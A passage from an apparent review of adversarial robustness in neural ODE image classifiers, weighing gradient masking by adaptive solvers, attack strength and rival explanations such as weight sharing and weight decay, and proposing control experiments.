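| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.01 | 87.46 | 37.20 | 8.36 |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

Networks had nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images with every solver, but only those using the adaptive solver, DOPRI5, kept any accuracy under attack, and they lost much of it when PGD ran for more iterations. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining resistance to gradient masking by the adaptive step sizes. They found that the solver's steps shifted during an attack. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver covered the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps, and the point between them moved from 0.262 after one PGD iteration to 0.244 after 1,000. A looser tolerance produced larger shifts and higher accuracy under attack, as expected if adaptive step sizes mask gradients.

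Two further attacks, one that uses a different loss and one that needs no gradients, were run only on the stabilised networks. They removed most of the apparent robustness there, but we can't tell from these tests how far they would have lowered the plain ODENet's 13.14% accuracy under attack.

The fixed-step results do not show how robust an accurately solved neural ODE is. With a step size of 1, Euler's method covers the whole interval in one step, which makes the ODENet an ordinary residual network. The Runge–Kutta method also takes only one step, though it evaluates the dynamics four times. Ott and colleagues' networks needed at least 17 Euler steps on CIFAR-10 to behave like differential equations. A fairer test would use a fixed-step solver with many small steps.

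Masking by adaptive steps cannot explain the results of Yan and colleagues, because their solver took steps of a fixed size. They differentiated directly through those steps, which gives the correct gradient for the network as the computer runs it. PGD was also more effective than FGSM at the same budget, so one common symptom of masking was absent. On SVHN at 5/255, for example, the noise-trained ODENet had 49.4% accuracy under FGSM and 27.2% under PGD.

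The attacks may still have been too short. Yan and colleagues did not state how many steps their PGD attack took. In the solver comparison, increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered one ODENet's accuracy by almost 30 points. The drop might be smaller with a fixed solver, whose gradients are easier to follow, but a short attack can stop before it finds the worst perturbation.

Carrara and colleagues observed the effect of solver tolerance a year before Huang and colleagues did, and interpreted it differently. For the ODE-only network on CIFAR-10, loosening the tolerance from 0.0001 to 1 cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 28% at a budget of 0.01, while the error on unperturbed images rose only from 9.1% to 11.3%. Carrara and colleagues suggested that less precise integration blurs the decision boundaries and so weakens the perturbation.

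One could distinguish this explanation from gradient masking by creating adversarial examples with a precise solver and then classifying them with a loose one. If the examples still fooled the model, the loose solver would only have kept the attack from finding them. If they failed, gradient-free attacks could check whether the model had other adversarial examples under the loose solver.

### Rival explanations for the ODENet's lead

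Repeated processing is the best-supported explanation for the ODENet's lead in the original MNIST tests. But the control experiment used shared weights throughout, so it cannot separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of applying more layers. Sharing limits what a network can learn, which may keep it from fitting fragile details. To separate the two effects, one could train 20-block residual networks with and without shared weights, multiplying each correction by 0.05 to match the neural ODE's total time. If the lead came from sharing, only the network with shared weights would match the ODENet.

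Weight decay is another possible explanation. The coefficient was 0.0005 for both architectures, but the same penalty can affect them differently because an ODENet uses the penalised weights ten times. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, which had no weight decay, the neural ODE and the ResNet were almost equal. This is consistent with the weight decay explanation, but their powerful shared extractor could also account for it.

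Weight decay may have had little direct effect on the flow, because group normalisation followed every convolution in the small ODENets and largely cancels any change in the overall size of that convolution's weights. Halving the weights would reduce the penalty but leave the normalised output almost unchanged. Weight decay could still act through the last layer or by changing the course of training. Retraining both architectures with several weight-decay coefficients, including zero, would show whether the lead depends on weight decay.

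The lead could also come from the feature extractor. Both networks used the same extractor design, but each extractor was trained together with the layers after it and may have learned to amplify perturbations by a different amount. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues bypassed the extractor by applying FGSM directly to the features. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy fell to zero without a neural ODE and to 18.5% with a plain one. This suggests that the layers after the extractor can contribute some robustness. But the scale of the features may differ between networks, so the same budget may be a harsher test of one than of the other.

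Weak attacks could have exaggerated the ODENets' lead over the CNNs without creating all of it, since the ODENets also did better under random noise. Running AutoAttack on the original networks, and PGD with many steps and several restarts as a further check, would give a better estimate of its size. If the lead shrank much more than the ODENets' accuracy under noise would suggest, the original attacks probably missed more adversarial examples for the ODENets than for the CNNs.

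Measuring sensitivity directly would complement these tests. One could compute the largest FTLE of each neural ODE, which *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* treats as a local indicator of vulnerability, and the corresponding expansion factor for the middle of a residual network. Comparing the two at the same test images, along with how much each extractor amplifies perturbations and how far the correct class's score leads the others, would show where any difference in robustness comes from. If the neural ODE expanded perturbations as much as the repeated residual block did, its dynamics would not explain the ODENet's greater robustness.

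The missing experiment for TisODE is simpler. It would compare time-invariant dynamics trained with and without the steady-state loss, on both clean and noisy images, and measure expansion factors as well as accuracy under attack. If the loss helped only when training on noisy images, that would support the idea that it works by exposing unstable directions around the training data.
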